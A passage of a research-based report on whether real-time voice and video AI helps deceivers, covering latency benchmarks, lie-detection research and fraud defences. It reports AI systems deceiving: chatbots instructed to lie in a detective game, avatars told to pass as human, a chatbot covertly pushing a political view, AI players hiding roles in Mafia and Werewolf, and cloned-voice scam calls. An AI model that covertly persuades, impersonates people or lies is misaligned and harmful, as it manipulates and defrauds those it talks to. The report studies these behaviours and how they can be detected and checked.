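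|---|---|---|
| Enough silence to decide the turn is over (assumed) | 0.50 s | 0.50 s |
| Transcript settles | 0 s | 0.50 s |
| Language model writes the reply | 0.77 s | 0.77 s |
| Synthetic voice produces its first sound (assumed) | 0.20 s | 0.20 s |
| Network delay (assumed) | 0.10 s | 0.10 s |
| Total | 1.57 s | 2.07 s |

This is close to the delay of one to two seconds that VentureBeat described as common in standard voice services in 2026.

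The language model takes the most time, but a faster one wouldn't be enough to match human timing. Even if every other step were instant, the half-second wait for silence would be more than twice the typical human gap, and shortening it would make the assistant cut people off more often.

Real cascades can be much slower than this budget. For *The DeepSpeak-Agentic Dataset*, Barrington, Bohacek and Farid (2026) recorded video calls between people and AI avatars. The avatars took 3.79 seconds to reply on average, with delays ranging from almost nothing to 37 seconds.

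When OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024, it said the model's average delay was 0.32 seconds, compared with 2.8 seconds for ChatGPT's earlier cascade using GPT-3.5 and 5.4 seconds using GPT-4. Later OpenAI voice models have been slower in benchmarks. GPT-Realtime, for example, took 1.47 seconds in results that Chen and colleagues reproduce. The launch figure may have left out network delay or the wait for silence, which would explain much of the difference.

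### The systems of 2026

OpenAI released GPT-Live, the full-duplex system behind ChatGPT's current voice mode, on 8 July 2026. It can say "mhmm" while someone is talking, wait through a pause, or interrupt. When a question calls for a web search or longer reasoning, GPT-Live delegates it to a slower model (GPT-5.5 at launch) and keeps talking while it waits. OpenAI says that more than 150 million people a week talk to ChatGPT with features such as Voice and Dictation. Some of them only dictate messages, so presumably fewer hold live conversations.

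In September, the company let other businesses start building the larger version, GPT-Live-1, into their products, including phone services. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) lists the voice model at five cents a minute. A ten-minute call would cost 50 cents plus the cost of the reasoning model, which is close to the figure assumed in the earlier phone fraud example. ChatGPT offers only preset voices, with safeguards against imitating real people, and businesses have to apply for a custom voice. These limits would make it hard to use GPT-Live to pose as someone's nephew, but they do less to stop a caller from posing as a bank employee the victim doesn't know.

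ByteDance had put a full-duplex model, Seeduplex, into its Doubao app by 9 April. ByteDance Seed's *Introducing Seed Full-Duplex Speech LLM* (2026) reports that Seeduplex replies about 250 milliseconds sooner than the model it replaced and cuts in too early 40% less often. In ByteDance's comparison with conversations between people, Seeduplex was slightly better than the human average at responding to interruptions, but a "considerable gap" remained in overall conversational fluency.

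Thinking Machines announced a research preview of a model that works in 200-millisecond slices and takes in both sound and video. The company's *Interaction Models* reports that the model started replying after 0.40 seconds on average, compared with 0.57 seconds for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live and 1.18 for OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2.0, both on their fastest settings. The Thinking Machines model's delay is twice the human average across ten languages but shorter than the Danish average of 0.47 seconds.

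Full-duplex models are also available to download. Nvidia's PersonaPlex, released in January 2026, builds on Moshi, a 2024 model from the French laboratory Kyutai. Roy, Raiman and colleagues explain in *NVIDIA PersonaPlex* that the user sets the model's voice with an audio sample and its role with a written description. In one demonstration, it plays a bank employee who has to verify the identity of a customer whose $1,200 payment was declined. This is ordinary customer service, but a similar role would suit voice phishing (fraud in which a caller pretends to be someone the victim trusts). When a model runs on someone's own computer, no company monitors the call.

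Building a full-duplex speech system no longer requires a huge budget. Chen and colleagues gave an existing model full-duplex ability by training it for about 30 hours on one high-end chip. That model had already learned from large amounts of audio, so the full cost was much higher, but someone else had already paid most of it.

Block, the payments company, released a preview of its speech model Dessa in October 2026. Block's *Dessa* says the model was trained only on human speech, without any text, and on hundreds of times fewer words than a text model. It runs on a high-end MacBook Pro. Block is giving a small group of safety researchers early access to look for risks it hasn't anticipated. The company has published recordings but no benchmark scores, so Dessa's timing is hard to compare with that of other models.

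### What Full-Duplex-Bench measures

Full-Duplex-Bench is a widely used test of conversational timing. It plays recorded or synthetic speech to a system and examines what the system does. The original version covers four situations:

- Pause handling: the user stops to think, and the system should stay quiet.
- Backchannel: the user talks at length, and the system should signal attention without taking over.
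- Turn-taking: the user finishes, and the system should reply promptly.
- Interruption: the user breaks in while the system is talking, and it should respond to what they say.

The main score is the share of clips in which the system takes the turn, which should be low during pauses and high when the user has finished. Chen and colleagues collected published results for several systems and added their own.

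| System | Takes the turn during a pause | Takes the turn when the user finishes | Delay when the user finishes | Delay after an interruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonaPlex | 58–66% | 99% | 0.07 s | 0.40 s |
| Moshi | 98–99% | 94% | 0.27 s | 0.26 s |
| Freeze-Omni | 48–64% | 34% | 0.95 s | 1.41 s |
| Chen and colleagues' system | 17–27% | Nearly 100% | 0.44 s | 0.60 s |
| Gemini Live 2.0 | 26–31% | 66% | 1.30 s | 1.18 s |
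| GPT-Realtime | 1–12% | 100% | 1.47 s | 1.50 s |

The ranges for pauses cover two sets of clips, one synthetic and one recorded from real conversations.

Speech models that reply faster also tend to cut in more often when a speaker pauses. GPT-Realtime almost never cuts in during a pause, but it takes about a second and a half to reply. PersonaPlex and Moshi reply almost immediately but talk through most pauses. Chen and colleagues' system balances the two better, which suggests that the trade-off isn't fixed, but it still cuts in on about a quarter of the pauses in real conversations.

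The models' backchannels are further from human behaviour. GPT-Realtime produced about one every two and a half minutes, PersonaPlex one every 40 seconds, and Chen and colleagues' system one every 14 seconds. The benchmark also compares the timing of these backchannels with that of people's, on a scale where 0 means an identical pattern and 1 means no overlap. PersonaPlex came closest to the human pattern, with a score of 0.65.

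A later version, v1.5, tests what happens when another sound overlaps with the system's speech. The system should stop for an interruption but carry on if the user says "mm-hm", talks to someone else in the room, or has a television on. OpenAI's GPT-4o Realtime stopped within about 0.2 seconds in every situation. That is a good reaction to an interruption, but the model also responded to 91% of remarks meant for someone else. Gemini Live ignored all side conversations but responded to only 33% of interruptions.

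Newer models do better. By Thinking Machines' own measurements, its model averaged 77.8 on v1.5, and its rivals scored between 39 and 54. OpenAI reports that GPT-Live-1 scored 30 percentage points higher on Full-Duplex-Bench than its earlier voice model, GPT-Realtime-2.1. But OpenAI didn't give a delay in milliseconds when it announced GPT-Live-1's launch in ChatGPT, so the model's speed is hard to compare with the human figure.

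### Why some delays look too short

PersonaPlex's delay of 0.07 seconds would make it faster to reply than most people. But *M3-DuplexBench* (Fukuda, Ando and colleagues, 2026) points out that the original scoring method can count speech that began before the user had finished. So a system that talks over people can get credit for an almost instant reply.

Their own benchmark accepts replies that start up to 0.4 seconds early, since people overlap by that much too. PersonaPlex's average delay was 1.41 seconds in recordings of real English conversations and 0.35 seconds in synthetic question-and-answer sessions. Moshi's average delays were 1.60 and 1.79 seconds. The recordings and the scoring both differed, so the scoring may not explain the whole change. It may be easier to tell that a question is over than that someone chatting has finished.

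The new benchmark may make some models look slower than they are. It plays recordings of the user that don't change in response to what the model says, so the conversation can stop making sense. When Fukuda and colleagues gave the models the original human side of the conversation as context, several responded sooner.

Early and late replies can cancel out in an average, as they nearly did in the figures for Japanese speakers. Fukuda and colleagues therefore also measured the gap between the start of each model's reply and the moment the person in the original recording started to speak. Moshi-RL, a version of Moshi with extra training in conversational behaviour, had the shortest average delay in English chat, at 0.58 seconds, but its replies started an average of 1.47 seconds earlier or later than the person's. The best model on this measure, BayLing-Duplex, was off by an average of 1.42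 seconds.

These errors are larger than most gaps between turns in human conversation, which counts against the idea that speech models in general have reached human timing. However, Fukuda and colleagues tested only open models, not GPT-Live, Seeduplex or the Thinking Machines model.

### Speaking up without being asked

People sometimes take the floor because of what they have just heard, for example to correct a mistake or warn of danger. Peng, Nuchged and colleagues (2026), in *Full-Duplex Speech Models Take the Floor When Asked, Not When Needed*, tested whether speech models do this. They wrote 40 monologues of about 50 seconds on everyday topics. In each, they changed one sentence so that the speaker asked a question, stated something false or mentioned doing something dangerous. They also shortened the pauses between words to keep the models from simply reacting to silence.

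PersonaPlex started speaking within four seconds of a neutral sentence 10% of the time. The share was 7% after a false claim, 16% after a danger, 34% after a direct question, and 83% after a silence of a second and a half. Another model, MiniCPM-o 4.5, spoke up in 98% of the trials with a silence and almost never in the others.

PersonaPlex spoke up about as often after a true sentence as after a false one, even when the speaker had begun by asking it to interrupt if they said anything wrong. Peng and colleagues also gave it ten seconds of silence after the key sentence, which helped little. It nearly always said something, but it challenged only 15% of the false claims and warned about only 7% of the dangers. Moshi spoke in fewer than half of these trials. When it did reply, it challenged the false claim only 14% of the time and warned of the danger only 4% of the time.

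This weakens the threshold view's picture of a persuader that changes course mid-sentence when a listener starts to object. A model that reacts mostly to questions and silences can't do that well. It could still run a simple scam call, because the caller does most of the talking and mainly needs to answer questions. Peng and colleagues tested open models, and stronger models may notice more. Thinking Machines says its model can interject when something in the conversation or on video warrants it.

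Results from another benchmark, InteractionBench, suggest that open models trail commercial ones more in knowledge than in timing. In the results that Chen and colleagues reproduce, PersonaPlex, an open model, passed 68% of the timing tests, compared with 70% for GPT-Realtime. But it completed only 18% of the spoken tasks correctly, compared with 70% for GPT-Realtime. A fraudulent caller built on PersonaPlex would therefore have fairly good timing but make many mistakes.

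### One model talks while another thinks

A voice model has a fraction of a second to start its reply, but a reasoning model may need many seconds to work out a good answer. In Thinking Machines' results, letting Gemini 3.1 Flash Live reason for longer raised its score on a spoken reasoning test from 71% to 97%, but also raised its reply delay on Full-Duplex-Bench from 0.57 to 0.94 seconds. Thinking Machines says its own larger models are still too slow for live conversation.

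Delegation avoids some of this conflict. In Go and colleagues' system, the process has four steps:

1. The voice model recognises that it needs outside information and produces a special token.
2. A larger language model reads a transcript of the conversation and starts working on an answer.
3. The voice model says something that doesn't depend on the answer.
4. The answer arrives as text, and the voice model uses it to finish its reply.

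Step 2 took 1.08 seconds on average with a language model running alongside it. At 150 words a minute, the voice model needs only about three words, such as "let me check", to fill that time. A 20-second search would take about 50 words to fill.

The gain in knowledge can be large. On a trivia test, Moshi alone answered 23% of the questions correctly, while Go and colleagues' system, which uses a similar voice model, answered 84% when paired with GPT-4.1. *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, gives OpenAI's results for GPT-Live. GPT-Live scored 84.2% on graduate-level science questions, compared with 45.3% for Advanced Voice Mode, and 75.2% on a test of finding obscure facts online, compared with 0.7%. Because OpenAI compared GPT-Live with an older product, some of the improvement may come from the voice model itself.

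Under the information view, delegation removes one possible limit on spoken persuasion, because a live AI can now draw on the facts and arguments of a frontier text model, although it still can't say them any faster.

The conversation can suffer, however. In another test, Go and colleagues' system used filler phrases in 96% of its conversations and interrupted the user in 74%, compared with 17% and 14% for GPT-Realtime. An excuse for a delay also has to suit the role. For example, a caller posing as a nephew can't plausibly ask for a moment to look up basic facts about his family.

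The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without written reasoning. This may reduce the need for two models.

### Whether listeners take the machine for a person

In typed chat, AI has already passed a classic Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a person from a machine. According to UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans*, the models did well when researchers gave them a human character to play, partly because they made the kinds of mistakes people make.

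Passing as human has been harder for machines in speech. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Machine?*, recorded 28 people in conversations of 20 to 60 seconds each with nine systems, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Then 397 people listened to these recordings and to conversations between humans, and judged whether one of the speakers was a machine. Listeners took the systems for human between 7% and 31% of the time. They recognised real people as human 87% of the time in English and 70% in Chinese.

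The systems made sense and remembered what the other person had said almost as well as people did. Their voices gave them away, with regular rhythm, weak emphasis, and few "ums" or audible breaths. But the voice wasn't the only problem. When Li and colleagues used speech synthesis to read out scripted conversations, listeners mistook them for human more often than they did most of the live systems.

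Li and colleagues evened out the gaps between speakers and removed many of the human conversations that contained interruptions, so their study didn't test timing. It also used systems from 2025 or earlier, which are older than GPT-Live, Seeduplex and Dessa. The listeners never spoke to the machine, so they couldn't test it with their own questions. A judge on a live call could, but would have less attention for how the voice sounded.

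Listeners may be quick to suspect real people too. In *AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers*, a study of 4,100 US adults, participants heard recorded calls or read transcripts. They correctly identified AI voices 70% of the time, but they also mistook real callers for AI between 54% and 76% of the time, depending on the scenario, so many of them may have suspected nearly every caller. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, Müller and Choong (2026) found that 1,768 listeners were about as good at spotting fake voices as people in a 2021 study, but their accuracy on real voices was 64.1%, down from 72.7%.

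A convincing voice also has to sound like the same person throughout a call. Hugging Face's *Introducing Real World VoiceEQ* (2026) says that voice models now respond at conversational speed but can still sound like different people at different times. Someone who knows the real nephew might notice this even if every reply came on time.

### Live video avatars

Barrington and colleagues paid 200 adults to join a video call with an avatar, without warning them that it was a machine. The avatar had instructions to present itself as human. Afterwards, the researchers asked each person how long they had taken to realise that they were talking to an AI.

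| Time to realise | Share of people |
|---|---|
| Within 10 seconds | 80.5% |
| 10–30 seconds | 13.0% |
| 30–60 seconds | 2.0% |
| 1–2 minutes | 0.5% |
| More than 5 minutes | 3.0% |
| Never | 1.0% |

People may have overstated how quickly they noticed, because they learned from the question that the other party was an AI, and few people like to admit they were fooled. But even if many were overconfident, these avatars were far from passing as human.

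The avatars said an average of 987 words per call, 46% more than the people did, in calls that averaged about 11 minutes. At that rate, an avatar would say about 1,240 words in 14 minutes, so the earlier estimate of 1,050 words for a spoken AI may be slightly low.

Video made in advance is more convincing than video generated live. In a test of *Avatar V* (2026), a system that generates recorded clips, annotators saw a generated video next to a real one of the same person and picked the real one 77.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Noticing an avatar on a call is a different task, but the result suggests that a deceiver who needs to answer live currently has to accept a less convincing face.

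In the live calls, people most often mentioned unnatural movement (18.0% of the cues they gave), the voice (16.1%) and facial expressions (11.3%). Response delay and other timing problems made up only 6.6%, although the avatars took nearly four seconds to reply on average. The avatars spoke first, and their turns averaged 17 seconds, so many people probably recognised the machine before they had waited for a reply. The low share of timing cues therefore doesn't mean that people will tolerate such a delay.

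## Does live contact help the deceiver or the person deceived?

Live contact lets a deceiver notice doubts and repair a story, but it also lets the target ask questions. In experiments with human liars, people who simply talk with a liar become a little more trusting and no better at spotting lies. People who ask the right questions can do much better, especially if they have facts to check the answers against. There is less evidence about AI liars, but people who questioned one in a public trial did only slightly better than chance.

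### How a conversation can help a liar

In 1996, the communication researchers David Buller and Judee Burgoon proposed interpersonal deception theory, which holds that lying in conversation works differently from lying in a one-way message. According to EBSCO's *Interpersonal deception theory*, the theory covers false statements, concealment and evasive answers, and describes how liars adapt to feedback as they go.

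Suppose someone calls a woman and claims to be her nephew in jail. If she sounds doubtful, the caller knows at once that the story needs work. She may even help him by guessing which nephew he is or suggesting why he sounds strange. Meanwhile, she has to follow the story, think of replies and stay polite, which leaves her less attention for judging whether what he says makes sense.

The liar is under pressure too, but Buller and Burgoon expect the liar to have the advantage, because feedback and the familiar rhythm of conversation make a lie easier to deliver. Feedback can also help the person being deceived. *Interpersonal Deception*, by Burgoon, Buller and colleagues, reports an interview experiment in which people perceived both suspicion and deceit when they were present.

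### Are people easier to fool when they take part?

*Does Participation Affect Deception Success?* (Burgoon, Buller and Floyd, 2001) tested the theory on 64 students. Speakers answered four questions, on subjects such as a recent mistake or their worst job, and misled their partner on two of them. Some pairs had a normal conversation, while in others the speaker talked without interruption.

Listeners then rated the answers from 1 to 7 for qualities such as clarity and fluency. When the speaker talked alone, truthful answers averaged 5.03 and deceptive ones 4.57. In conversation, the averages were 5.27 and 5.26, so a listener could no longer tell truthful answers from deceptive ones by their delivery.

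The evidence that conversation made people worse at spotting lies is weaker. If conversation had no effect, a difference at least as large as the one in the main comparison would appear about 8% of the time (p = 0.077). Speakers in conversation may also have told milder lies. On a 0–10 scale of truthfulness, they rated their deceptive answers about 6 points below their truthful ones, versus nearly 8 points for speakers who talked alone. This difference could also be due to chance.

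The listeners didn't know that anyone would lie, and their main job was to keep the conversation flowing. Their position was much the same as that of someone who answers a scam call, but different from that of an auditor looking for deception.

*The effects of participation on the ability to judge deceit*, by Dunbar, Ramirez and Burgoon, compared people who took part in a conversation with people who only observed it. Those who took part judged the speaker more leniently and less accurately. This may not be an independent test, because according to the 2001 paper, the same three researchers had already made such a comparison with that paper's data.

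A larger review, Bond and DePaulo's *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (2006), supports the finding about leniency but not the one about accuracy. It combined results from 206 documents and 24,483 judges. In 11 experiments that directly compared conversation partners with onlookers, the two groups were about equally good at telling lies from truths. In five, the partners were more inclined to believe the speaker.

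More trust can help a liar even if a judge's overall accuracy stays the same. Suppose a judge hears 100 truths and 100 lies, and correctly identifies 61 of the truths and 47 of the lies. If the judge becomes more trusting and identifies 66 truths and 42 lies, the total is still 108 out of 200, but the judge has believed five more lies.

Those starting figures match the averages that Bond and DePaulo found. People judged statements correctly 54% of the time overall, when guessing would give 50%, but they recognised only 47% of lies. Police officers, judges and other professionals were no better than anyone else at judging the same statements.

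People detected lies about equally well from audio, video with sound, and written transcripts, but did worse with silent video. Moving from typed chat to a phone call therefore probably wouldn't help a target spot lies, unless the target used the call to ask better questions.

### Questions that expose a liar

Timothy Levine, another deception researcher, argues that people do badly in these studies because they usually have to rely on how the speaker behaves. In *Expertise in Deception Detection Involves Actively Prompting Diagnostic Information* (2014), Levine, Clare and colleagues let experts question the suspects instead.

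*Decades of lie detection research has been unrealistic* (Jarrett, 2014) describes an experiment in which students played a quiz for cash with a partner who secretly worked for the researchers. The person running the quiz left the room, which gave them a chance to look at the answers. An expert interrogator spent about four minutes with each student, asking how they knew the answers they had got right and what their partner would say about the game. The interrogator correctly classified all 33 students. In a second experiment, five US federal agents conducted 89 interviews, and in 97.8% of them the agents correctly judged whether cheating had occurred.

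These figures are less impressive than they seem. Only four of the first 33 students had cheated, so someone who called every student honest would have been right 88% of the time. All four confessed after the interrogator warned of an investigation into sabotage and suggested that cheating for the money wouldn't be so bad. In the second experiment, the agents obtained confessions in 34 of the 40 cases of cheating. Vrij, Meissner and Kassin (2015) criticised the study in *Problems in expert deception detection and the risk of false confessions*. According to Levine and Blair's (2018) reply, *Accurate expert deception detection*, the critics argued that the task was so easy that anyone could have done it perfectly.

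Confessions don't explain all of the agents' accuracy, however. The agents made only two mistakes about whether cheating had occurred, so assuming they believed the confessions, they must have caught at least four of the six cases of cheating without a confession. That is a good result, but six cases are too few to establish a general rate. Levine and Blair reply that getting an honest confession is a legitimate way to detect a lie, and that the conditions for doing so are common outside the laboratory.

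Other studies suggest that accuracy in detecting lies depends heavily on the questions asked. In *Diagnostic Utility*, Blair, Clare and Levine (2013) report that useful questions raised accuracy above 70% in three studies, and that small changes in questioning could also push it below chance. Levine (2023) had 81 South Korean students judge interviews with Americans. The students were right about 30% of the time after poor questions and up to 65% after good ones.

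One of the best methods for detecting lies is to hold back evidence. Suppose an investigator has a video of a suspect entering an office. If the investigator mentions the video first, a guilty suspect can invent a reason for being there. If the investigator asks where the suspect was without mentioning it, a guilty suspect may deny having gone in, while an innocent one has no reason to. Social Science Space's *Putting the Detective Work in Lie Detection* (2015) says this approach raised accuracy to 85%.

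*Active Deception Detection* concludes that people who merely interact or ask questions detect lies about as well as people who watch passively. They can do better by checking the facts, asking questions designed to bring out signs of a lie, or encouraging an honest admission.

Burgoon and Levine still disagree about theory. In *Rejoinder to Levine, Clare et al.'s Comparison of the Park-Levine Probability Model*, Burgoon argues that Levine's rival model describes how accurate people are without explaining why, and that Levine's team misrepresented interpersonal deception theory. The experiments conflict less than the theories do, because Burgoon's listeners didn't suspect anything, while Levine's interrogators knew what might have happened and were trying to find out. A phone scammer benefits when the target suspects nothing, and has to keep the target from starting to investigate.

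### Which findings carry over to machines

A machine doesn't get nervous or tired, so the strain of a deceptive conversation falls mostly on the human. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011), which analysed 66 behavioural cues, found that people strongly associate deception with seeming incompetent. A model that answers fluently and promptly may avoid giving that impression.

The advantage that Buller and Burgoon attribute to feedback depends on the model. A strong language model can respond to a doubt the target states openly, but it is more likely to miss a hesitant tone, especially if it works from a transcript. The open speech models that Peng and colleagues tested rarely reacted to a false or dangerous statement unless the speaker asked a question or went quiet.

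Some of Levine's methods carry over to AI better than others. A student may confess out of guilt or fear of an investigation, but neither motive obviously applies to a model instructed to keep a secret. Checking facts should work as well on a machine as on a person. If asked about last month's family dinner, a model posing as a nephew has to avoid the question or guess, unless someone has told it what happened. It may also contradict itself later in the call, although, unlike a human liar, it can have the full transcript available.

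Interrupting the caller could reveal a machine too, because some speech models keep talking or respond to the wrong person. But this wouldn't show that the caller is deceptive, because a legitimate automated assistant might fail in the same way.

Unlike the target of a phone call, an auditor can put the same question to many copies of a model, compare the answers, and check them against records of what the model did. *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* (2025) cites research in which a model's answers to certain follow-up questions were strongly correlated with whether it had lied earlier. An auditor who knows which questions to ask could use this correlation to help detect lies, even if the answers look innocent to an ordinary reader.

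### Questioning a chatbot that may lie

*RogueAI* (Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people could catch an AI liar by questioning it. Visitors to a science festival in Italy played a detective game with two chatbots, both running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. One was instructed to tell the truth about an incident, such as a hacked email account, while the other was allowed but not required to lie. Players could ask each chatbot up to four questions before choosing which one to shut off.

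Players chose correctly in 235 of 415 games, or 56.6%, when guessing would give 50%. Those who used all eight questions did no better, at 56.4%. Accuracy was lower in games where the player accused a chatbot directly (50.6%, compared with 60.2% in other games) and in games where the player asked about specific facts of the case (52.8%, compared with 59.5%). These gaps are small enough to be due to chance, but there is no sign that either approach helped.

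The lying chatbot left clues. It asked the player questions roughly three times as often as the truthful one, and it hedged in 30% of its answers, compared with 17%. A simple statistical model that used these clues and the length of the answers identified the liar 75.6% of the time. Comparing the players with this model is somewhat unfair to them, because it was trained on hundreds of games in which the liar was labeled, and most players had no such practice.

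The game also left out much of what makes active questioning work. Players had no hidden evidence and couldn't check an alibi with anyone else, and both chatbots had strict instructions never to reveal their roles. The result therefore shows how little questions achieve without outside facts, as when someone stays on the phone with a stranger. It applies less to an auditor with access to logs. It also doesn't show what happens in live speech, since players had no time limit and hearing the answers aloud was optional.

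### AI liars in social deduction games

In social deduction games such as Mafia and Werewolf, a few players secretly work against the rest, who try to identify them through discussion. Kao, Vats and Davis (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Text*, had copies of GPT-4o play 35 games of Mafia, with ten players and two mafia in each. Discussions lasted two and a half minutes per round, and each copy decided when to speak, which is closer to live conversation than taking turns.

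Another model then read the transcripts and tried to name the two mafia. Averaged over different stages of the games, it got at least one right 52.3% of the time in the AI games and 58.6% in 28 games between humans. Kao and colleagues conclude that AI players deceive more effectively than humans. But random guessing would also have scored slightly higher in the human games, because they had fewer players on average. Subtracting the guessing rates leaves 14.5 points for the AI games and 18.3 for the human games. This difference of less than 4 points comes from a few dozen games and could easily be chance.

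The AI players also wrote far more than people could. The published averages are about 29,500 words for an AI game and 430 for a human game. If the discussions kept to their time limit, the AI players wrote about 3,700 words a minute. The same words would take more than three hours to say at an ordinary speaking rate. A human player couldn't follow such a discussion or question anyone in it, so the study can't show how the same AI would do against people in speech.

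Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tells of a Lying Machine*, looked for verbal signs of deception in 150 Chinese games of Werewolf between 12 AI models. They compared ordinary wolves, who have a secret to hide, with ordinary villagers. Wolves used more words expressing certainty than villagers did, and also more expressing uncertainty, so neither confidence nor hesitation alone would be a reliable sign.

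Given a few labelled examples, five AI judges were right 61% to 70% of the time when judging from a single statement whether the speaker was a wolf, compared with 50% for guessing. Detection may improve with longer exposure. A score based on each player's wording ranked a random wolf above a random villager 56% of the time after one turn and 64% after three, but the later figure excludes players who had already left the game.

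Cui and colleagues didn't check whether any statement was true, so the judges may have detected the wolf's role in the game rather than its lies. Still, the two game studies and the Italian experiment suggest that AI deceivers leave traces that software can detect at better than chance rates. The Italian players mostly missed such traces, even with time to reread the answers, and a listener on the phone would have less time and no transcript.

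### Recognising a cloned voice

Many live frauds depend mainly on a lie about who is calling. Listeners in the voice phishing study described earlier suspected so many real callers that their suspicion was only weak evidence of an AI. Suppose one call in ten comes from an AI, and the listener flags 70% of AI callers and 54% of human callers, the lowest false-alarm rate in that study. Of every 1,000 calls, the listener would flag 70 from AI and 486 from people, so only about one flagged call in eight would come from an AI. At the study's highest false-alarm rate, 76%, a flagged call would be slightly less likely than the average call to come from an AI.

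Those listeners judged strangers. A relative might notice more mistakes in a clone, or might trust the familiar voice and stop looking for them.

People may detect an AI better by asking it questions than by listening to how it sounds. In typed chats for *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), interrogators were most accurate when they said something strange to see how the other party reacted, or tried known tricks for making a model break its instructions. Asking about the weather or human experiences was among the least effective approaches, probably because a language model can write a plausible answer to an ordinary question about anyone's life. A question about a particular shared memory is harder for a model because a plausible answer can still be wrong.

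### Live checks and calling back

In a challenge–response check, one party asks the other to do something unexpected at once, such as turning sideways or passing a hand in front of the face on a video call, or repeating an unusual phrase on a voice call. A recording made in advance will fail because its maker didn't know what the challenge would be. A system that generates the fake in real time may respond, but too slowly or with visible or audible errors.

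The timing part of such a check works only while fakes are slower than people. Suppose real people take between 0.5 and 1.5 seconds to start responding, including network delay. A checker who accepts anything up to 1.5 seconds passes all of them and rejects a fake that needs four seconds, about the average delay of the video avatars that Barrington and colleagues tested. If a newer fake needs only one second, no cut-off separates it from real people. A limit of 0.9 seconds would reject the fake, but also many genuine callers.

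Live contact can help the person deceived by revealing a fake's errors, but faster systems weaken this advantage. Live video at 25 frames a second leaves an average of 40 milliseconds to produce each frame, while a system making a recording can spend minutes on one. This limit is one reason surprising movements can expose a live fake. As hardware and models get faster, a system can do more work in the same 40 milliseconds, so its mistakes should become rarer.

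Checks based on a secret don't have this problem. Responding faster doesn't help an impostor guess a family code word or know what the real person said in private last week. Calling back on a number the target already has doesn't test the caller at all. The target hangs up and calls the real person's phone, so the impostor's voice and reply speed no longer matter.

| Check | What it relies on | Does a faster fake weaken it? | Main weakness |
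|---|---|---|---|
| Listening for an artificial voice | Flaws in the sound | Yes, if speed allows better quality | People also suspect real callers |
| Unexpected phrase or movement | Slow or faulty responses | Yes | Real people and networks can be slow too |
| Question about a shared memory | Private knowledge | No | The answer may be online, or the real person may forget |
| Agreed code word | A shared secret | No | People have to agree on it in advance |
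| Calling back on a known number | Reaching the real person directly | No | The person may not answer, or the target may not call |

Better live fakes can still make people less likely to call back, because someone who feels sure they recognised their nephew may see no reason to check. It is therefore safer to decide in advance which requests always need a callback than to leave the decision to someone already on the phone. For example, a company could require one for every change of bank details, even when the finance director has just asked for it on video.

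## What happens outside paid studies

A chatbot with a hidden political aim barely changed people's views over eight weeks of everyday use, because the subject seldom came up and the chatbot kept its arguments short when it did. This supports the reach view for politics. Phone fraud differs because the caller picks the subject. Official records can't show whether live AI has increased losses from phone fraud. In organised fraud, evidence from 2026 suggests that AI mostly helps human scammers and rarely replaces them.

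### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, researchers at Columbia and Yale built a chatbot and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. During the first four weeks, people got used to it through tasks such as planning trips. In August 2026, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 users into three groups:

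- 1,422 people used a version that secretly argued against their view of universal basic income (UBI), a regular cash payment to everyone.
- 1,106 people used an ordinary version.
- 632 people used the ordinary version, then had one openly persuasive conversation about UBI at the end.

The researchers paid participants for each week with at least ten conversations, but participants chose what to talk about. The secret instructions let the chatbot bring up universal basic income once per conversation, in a sentence or two, if the person was already discussing something like jobs, taxes or poverty.

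After eight weeks, the hidden arguments had moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (interval 0.000 to 0.069), about a tenth as much as the single open conversation did (0.36). If each answer were a vote, the hidden arguments would have changed the result by about 1 percentage point, which could be chance, and the open conversation would have changed it by 21.

The researchers had expected nearly everyone in the first group to come across a mention of UBI, but after five weeks only a third had. The researchers then gave every group economic news stories and suggested topics to create more openings for the subject, which raised the share to 60% by the end. Even so, UBI came up in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

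Lack of exposure explains only a factor of two in the gap between hidden persuasion and open conversation. Being in the hidden-persuasion group raised a person's chance of hearing the chatbot argue its assigned side by 51 percentage points. Dividing the measured effect of 0.034 by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 standard deviations on the people it reached. That is still only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation, so something else accounts for the remaining factor of five.

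One likely reason is that the chatbot said so little about UBI. The sentences that named UBI totaled a median of 54 words in a hidden-persuasion conversation and 212 in the open one, which fits the information view. Timing probably mattered too, because people answered the survey immediately after the open conversation but often days or weeks after a hidden argument. Repetition didn't seem to help. People whose earlier chats suggested they would give the chatbot the most openings received more than twice as many arguments as those expected to give it the fewest, but their opinions moved no further.

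Hidden persuasion can work better when people are certain to discuss the topic. In the third week, before the main experiment began, the researchers paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that secretly favoured social media. Their opinions moved by 0.168 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.101 standard deviations remained three weeks later.

People in the hidden-persuasion group also rated the chatbot 0.13 points higher, on a five-point scale, for trying to persuade them, and were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. The researchers argue that this would make covert persuasion costly for a company. But participants' trust in the chatbot and their actual use of it didn't detectably fall, so the cost may be small.

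The experiment covered one issue that few Americans have strong feelings about. The researchers expect smaller effects on more divisive issues, but they didn't train the model to persuade, as a company could. The platform had a voice mode, but the researchers didn't randomly assign anyone to use it, so the experiment can't show what speech would add. It is also a poor guide to companion chatbots, which people may tell about their worries every day, giving the chatbots many more openings, and to scam callers, who don't need to wait for an opening.

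### Recordings of scam calls

The voice phishing study described earlier tested six AI voice models across 37 conditions. Each participant heard or read a single call on a subject such as a bank card, a charity or a sister in trouble. They rated the caller and said whether they would do what the caller asked.

Overall, 16.5% answered "yes" or "unsure" to the AI callers. The most effective was a cloned voice posing as a sister in distress, at 36.1%. A human voice asking for a donation did nearly as well, at 32.6%, so an emotional appeal may matter as much as cloning. Ratings of the caller's persuasiveness predicted people's answers better than how human the caller sounded. That isn't strong evidence that persuasiveness caused the answers, because people inclined to comply will naturally rate the caller as persuasive.

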